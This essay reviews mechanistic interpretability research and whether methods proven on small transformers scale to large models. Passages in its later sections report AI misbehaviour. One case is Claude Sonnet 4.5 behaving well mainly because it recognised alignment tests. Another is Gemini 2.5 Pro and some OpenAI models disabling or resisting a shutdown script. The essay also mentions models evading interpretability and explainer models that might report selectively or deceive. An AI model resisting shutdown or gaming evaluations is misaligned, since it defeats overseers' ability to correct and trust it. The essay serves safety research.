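Circuit tracing combines sparse features with fixed attention weights, two ideas from work on one-layer transformers. Researchers first train a form of transcoder that describes the MLP layers with sparse features and lets a feature in one layer write to all later layers. For a particular prompt, they then hold the attention weights fixed, as Elhage and colleagues did in their path expansion. Together, these steps confine the non-linear parts to the features, so the researchers can compute each feature's direct effect on a later one. They keep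 the connections that contribute most to the answer and draw them as a graph. Finally, they change some of the features in the real model to check whether its output responds as expected from the graph.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer. The other uses features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

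The two routes match the division between the large and small circles in the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. The descriptions of the second route differ, since features for particular pairs of digits look more like entries in a table than like adding angles. But the two accounts could describe different aspects of one mechanism, as happened with the networks trained to combine shuffles. It is too early to tell without a study that applies both methods to the same model.

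Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from those successes, so they are better evidence of what the method can find than of how it would do on a prompt that someone else picked. Even a successful graph includes error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and it takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. The same difficulty remained on the QK side of one-layer attention-only models.

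Ladner and Althoff also object that each prompt needs its own correction term. The correction makes the substitute agree with the model on that prompt, but a description of the model's mechanism should hold for other prompts without new corrections. A quarter of prompts is therefore a generous estimate of how much of the model's behaviour the method explains in general.

### The same methods in 2026

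Research published in 2026 still relies heavily on tools that were first tried on very small models. Ladner and Althoff describe training a sparse substitute for a model's dense layers as the dominant way to deal with polysemantic neurons, and they examine two kinds, autoencoders and transcoders. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers several extensions of this idea, including cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, which look for features that several layers share. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* presents path expansion and the division of attention into QK and OV circuits as basic tools for transformers of any size.

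Other methods in the survey did not originate this way. Some use a language model to describe another model's activations in words, or train it to answer questions about them. These methods skip building a dictionary, which is attractive for a model with millions of features. Their answers are harder to check than a feature's effect on the logits of a one-layer model, because they come from a second network that may be wrong.

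Researchers have also begun to prove formal guarantees about language models, though these are much narrower than the ones Gross and colleagues proved for an entire one-layer model. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff take the activations that a sentence and its variants produce at one layer, draw a boundary around them, and calculate the largest error that the autoencoder or transcoder could make anywhere inside that boundary. They treat each layer separately because current software can't carry the calculation through the whole model.

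In the later layers, the possible error grew so large that the researchers doubt whether the features there can still be meaningfully interpreted. Attacks also produced large errors in those layers, so the calculation was not simply overestimating the error. Retraining an autoencoder with this test in mind lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90% and left an average of 14 features active at a time. Even then, the researchers could guarantee only that two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 when someone replaced its words with synonyms.

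## Are small models a good route to understanding large ones?

Researchers who study one-layer transformers to learn about models like GPT-3 rely on up to four premises:

- People can understand small models.
- The mechanisms they find there also occur in large models.
- Methods that work on small models can work on large ones.
- Findings about separate parts of a large model can add up to an account of the whole.

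A researcher who wants to know whether a large model has induction heads only needs to understand them in a small model and then look for them in the large one. Ruling out a hidden mechanism for deceiving users requires all four premises to be true, because the mechanism could be in any part of the model that the account leaves out.

### Can people understand small models?

Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. Researchers have largely explained the one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, while ARC has failed to explain a far smaller network with 432 parameters. ARC's standard for an explanation is stricter, but its failure still counts against the idea that a model is understandable if it is small enough.

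ARC thinks the field has invested too little in fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very large ones. It expects that models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy to understand before anyone fully understands one with billions.

*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's call for research proposals, makes an older argument for starting small. If researchers learned to explain small circuits well, there is a good chance they would also learn how to write an algorithm that does so at scale. According to the comments, it would count against this strategy if researchers explained many circuits but the work got no easier and produced nothing general. At the time, researchers had explained very few circuits outside low-level vision.

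There are more examples now, and the results are mixed. Dividing attention into QK and OV circuits has proved useful in many models, so researchers have learned something general. But explaining the networks trained to combine shuffles took three rounds, and each new task still takes a lot of manual work.

### Do the mechanisms and methods carry over?

Induction heads, sparse features and circular representations of numbers all occur in large models, but it is less clear how much they contribute to what those models do. Induction heads, for example, matter little for few-shot learning in the larger models tested so far. A one-layer transformer also favours linear features by design, so it may give too simple a picture of how deeper models store information.

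Small models also lack many of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to explain. One is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that researchers had predicted this behaviour for years but saw only minor signs of it before 2025. They could not have studied it in a model that writes barely coherent text.

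Methods may carry over to large models in some respects but not others. Bricken and colleagues hoped that applying sparse autoencoders to large models would mainly be an engineering problem, which AI companies are good at solving. Autoencoders did run on such models, and the DeepMind team, which spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, agrees that nothing broke at scale. But the team feels that in the first six months after the work on the 512-neuron model, it learned little about whether autoencoders could turn any activation into something readable. New designs had lower reconstruction error, but nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a given error meant for practical use.

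The team learned more by testing predictions. It expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they largely didn't. Autoencoders did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that the method was useful but didn't justify the amount of work going into it.

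The computation required is another obstacle. Circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, and Barez and colleagues report that training them can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. GPT-3 has about 19 times as many parameters.

A method might help us understand large models even if it is never used on one. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, works on weight-sparse transformers, which take too much compute to train at the largest sizes. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he proposes working upwards in stages, first using this approach to build a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Studying that model might reveal recurring patterns that would make an interpretable GPT-2 easier to build.

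A reader's comment on Gao's post recommends starting with even smaller models, by fully understanding one-layer models before moving to two layers and then four. If the depth kept doubling, it would take seven steps to reach GPT-3's 96 layers. Induction heads first appear in two-layer models, and deeper models could have other mechanisms that no shallower model has. Working in stages would let researchers study these mechanisms one at a time, but it could take longer than they have.

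### Do researchers pick the easy cases?

Another objection is that researchers choose tasks because they are easy to explain. Stephen Casper raised it in 2023, and the DeepMind team credits him as one of several people who made its points earlier.

The research group Redwood studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2* then asked readers to suggest more behaviours to explain. It gave one other example, producing the acronym "BGA" after "Big Government Agency". A behaviour that a reader can notice and describe in one sentence is more likely than most to follow a simple rule.

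However, a network that does an easy task can still be hard to understand. ARC can't explain the 432-parameter network, even though its task, finding the second-largest number in a list, is simple to describe. The more serious bias comes from publishing mainly the cases that worked. Gao acknowledges that neurons or connections picked at random from his group's sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in its published circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's random samples of weights suggest the same.

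It makes sense to start with easy cases when developing a method, since a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on harder ones. But success on easy cases doesn't show what share of a model is interpretable. To estimate that share, researchers have to choose parts or behaviours at random, before they know whether they can explain them.

### Do large models have short explanations?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large networks are complex systems and we shouldn't expect them to have short mechanistic explanations. On this view, success with a one-layer model is misleading because better tools won't remove a large model's complexity.

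A commenter on Gao's post makes a similar point by asking what full understanding would mean. If it means being able to answer any question about a model, a person would have to keep all of the model's detail in mind, including much of what it has learned about the world. If the person may look up the relevant part for each question, they still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong. The commenter wonders why anyone should call the goal ambitious if a well-supported answer is enough, without proof.

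Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. If so, it makes sense to ask how well a researcher's proposed explanation fits what is already in the network. But a network could contain such explanations for only some of what it does.

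The DeepMind team holds roughly that view. It thinks networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It believes interpretability has succeeded mainly with the readable structure and made little progress on the tail.

Even in the tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the attention scores have one simple, dominant pattern along with small irregularities that nobody has found a short way to describe. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott on complete explanations, but it isn't a reason to give up on partial ones, since the simple pattern is real and useful to know.

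The limits of a partial explanation matter most when someone claims that a model lacks something. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and find no circuit for deception. Such a circuit could still be in the other 70%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of the model they examined and claim only that they found no such circuit in that part.

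### Pragmatic and ambitious research

By late 2025, the disagreement had become a public debate about what interpretability researchers should do. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". The DeepMind team announced it had moved away from complete reverse engineering. The team aims to help artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, turn out well. It wants research to produce benefits within about ten years and gives extra weight to work that would help if AGI arrives in two to five years.

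The team asks researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. It also asks them to try the simplest methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders had not provided a better direction, despite years of work on them.

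Sometimes the simplest method doesn't require looking at a model's internals. In another experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Later work by another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

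These examples show that researchers can do useful work with little understanding of a model, but also that this makes their results harder to interpret. The direction subtracted from Claude might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, in which case the 8% would partly be a side effect. The DeepMind team considers this unlikely but lists it as a possibility to check. Researchers could tell whether it is true if they understood more fully what the direction does.

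Gao centres his case for complete understanding on the advantage of knowing a model's mechanism over only testing its behaviour. He compares testing to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead. He compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also expects AGI to differ a lot from current models. If developers know why a safety measure works, they have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

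A supporter argues, in a comment on his post, that a warning signal loses value once developers train against it, because the model can learn to evade it. The supporter suggests that deeper understanding might be harder to evade and would give developers more ways to fix the underlying cause. But Barez and colleagues warn that capable models might learn to resist better interpretability methods too, for example by spreading a computation over many parts.

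Both sides want research to have clear tests, but they disagree about which ones. Gao would replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, or randomise everything outside a proposed circuit, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually tighten them. As evidence of progress, he compares the circuit that Redwood found for the John and Mary task in 2022 with his group's recent ones. The older circuit leaves out the MLP layers and still has over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total. The newer ones explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As he partly acknowledges, the comparison favours the newer work, because his group trained its own models to be sparse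 while Redwood studied an existing one.

The DeepMind team would judge ambitious research by what it makes possible, and it doesn't accept lower approximation error as evidence of success. It accepts a correct prediction about behaviour as a test of understanding, and Gao's group made such a prediction about long nested lists. The team would still ask how that result helps with a safety problem.

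It applies the same standard to toy models and even to GPT-2 small. It argues that great projects on such models are possible but should have a convincing link to a safety goal, because researchers can too easily spend months on quirks that won't appear in larger models.

One commenter on the DeepMind team's post objects that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way, because Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected research to support. The team claims that the field has too much of it now, but finds it hard to say how much of that research is truly ambitious reverse engineering.

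The choice therefore depends partly on when AGI will arrive and how different it will be, and we can't learn either from experiments on one-layer models. These experiments can show whether complete explanations are getting easier to find. Evidence that they are would be Gao's best argument, and evidence that they aren't would be the DeepMind team's.

### Six research programmes

The field has since divided further. Barez and colleagues describe six research programmes and rate each on how well it scales and how well it would hold up against a model that tries to deceive its examiners.

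| Programme | Main aim | Scales to large models | Holds up against deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety without complete understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole mechanism | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how mechanisms form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and steer what training produces | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | High | Low |
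| Automated | Let software find and describe mechanisms | Medium | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" rating for ambitious research describes what a complete explanation would offer if researchers had one. According to Barez and colleagues, the results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings, and it is unclear whether they carry over to the largest models.

Work on one-layer transformers belongs mostly to the ambitious programme, but studies of how induction heads form are developmental. Researchers can also combine the programmes. Those who train weight-sparse models, for example, seek complete understanding by making a practical change to the model's design.

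Barez and colleagues warn against waiting for complete understanding before using a model, since partial understanding and good safeguards may be enough for ordinary services. They also consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer. Fully understanding a small model would not, on its own, show whether it does.

### From parts to a whole

Bricken and colleagues point out that even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and had a perfect list of a large model's features, they would still have to turn "microscopic insights into a more macroscopic understanding".

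In a one-layer transformer, a list of MLP features with their causes and effects covers most of what the layer does, because each feature acts on the logits directly. In a deep model, features also act on one another. With eight features per neuron, each of GPT-3's MLP layers would have 393,216 features. Counting every pair of features in different layers gives about 700 trillion possible direct connections. Most are probably negligible, but a list of features doesn't show which ones are.

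The parts may also behave differently when one of them is missing. The DeepMind team lists this effect, called self-repair, among the main obstacles to reverse engineering. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and a second head adds 2 only when the first is absent. Removing the first head lowers the logit by 1, removing the second changes nothing, and removing both lowers it by 3. The separate effects add up to only 1, so a researcher who tested each head alone would miss most of their joint effect.

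Explanations of how a model handles particular texts may not combine into an explanation of the whole model. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether every small region of possible inputs could have its own mechanistic explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Something like this happens in a one-layer transformer, where fixing the attention weights and the set of active neurons gives an exact account of how the model processes one text only. Features are an attempt to find descriptions that hold across texts.

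Large models may have structure above the level of individual features that would make them easier to understand. Anthropic's essay *Interpretability Dreams* describes how researchers might use such structure once they can deal with superposition. For example, they could understand families of related features together. A vision model may have a set of neurons that detect the same curve at different angles, so someone who understands one neuron needs only the angle to understand the next. The essay takes its examples mostly from vision models because superposition has made such structure much harder to find in language models. Feature splitting in the 512-neuron model is a modest sign that language models have it too, since the many features for "the" have related causes and effects.

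Others doubt that a list of features could support a safety audit. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël considers a proposal to check a model for deception by going through every type of feature in it. He finds the procedure very poorly specified and says similar attempts on vision models didn't quite work. Deception also need not have a feature of its own. Barez and colleagues note that features with harmless descriptions can contribute to deceptive behaviour, so a team that reads only the suspicious features could miss the deception.

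### Handing the analysis to AI

If there are too many parts for people to study, AI could study them instead. Bricken and colleagues raise this possibility but say, without explaining why, that "delegating the understanding of AI to AI may not be fully satisfying".

Barez and colleagues describe several risks of using models to explain other models. A model with a systematic bias can repeat the same mistake across millions of features, whereas a person who misreads one feature may well notice the mistake at the next. A model may also report only the results that worked, or give the explanation a researcher would probably like. If developers use its findings to improve the next generation of models, and then use those models for interpretability, the errors can reinforce themselves even as the scores go up. The explaining model might also be deceptive.

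Automated interpretability has advanced since the study of the 512-neuron model. Barez and colleagues describe newer systems that look for features, propose explanations, test them by intervention and audit models for hidden problems. Some can explain what a whole circuit does, while earlier systems could only find its components. The DeepMind team considers agents that carry out investigations one of the field's real achievements.

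Most of this work speeds up the study of individual parts. Explaining circuits goes further towards explaining the whole model, but each circuit still covers one behaviour or a narrow range of texts. The scores are also still unreliable, as the control with shuffled weights showed.

As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. At 256 features per neuron, GPT-3's dictionary would have 1.2 billion features, so a 5% sample would contain 60 million explanations. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about 500 working years. A random sample of 10,000 would take about a month, and if 10% of all the explanations were wrong, its estimate of the error rate would usually be within 0.6 percentage points. But it would find only about 1,000 of the 120 million wrong explanations. A dangerous feature with a harmless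 description would have about a 1 in 120,000 chance of being in the sample.

Barez and colleagues also recommend testing automated systems on mechanisms that people already understand, and small models are well suited to this. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a series of monthly challenges to work out the algorithm inside a small trained network, such as a one-layer transformer that finds the largest number in a list. An automated system could attempt the same puzzles, and researchers could check its answers by hand.

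ARC's standard has an advantage over a written explanation for networks that nobody understands yet. Researchers could compare an AI system's estimate of a network's accuracy with the measured accuracy, without trusting the system or following its reasoning.
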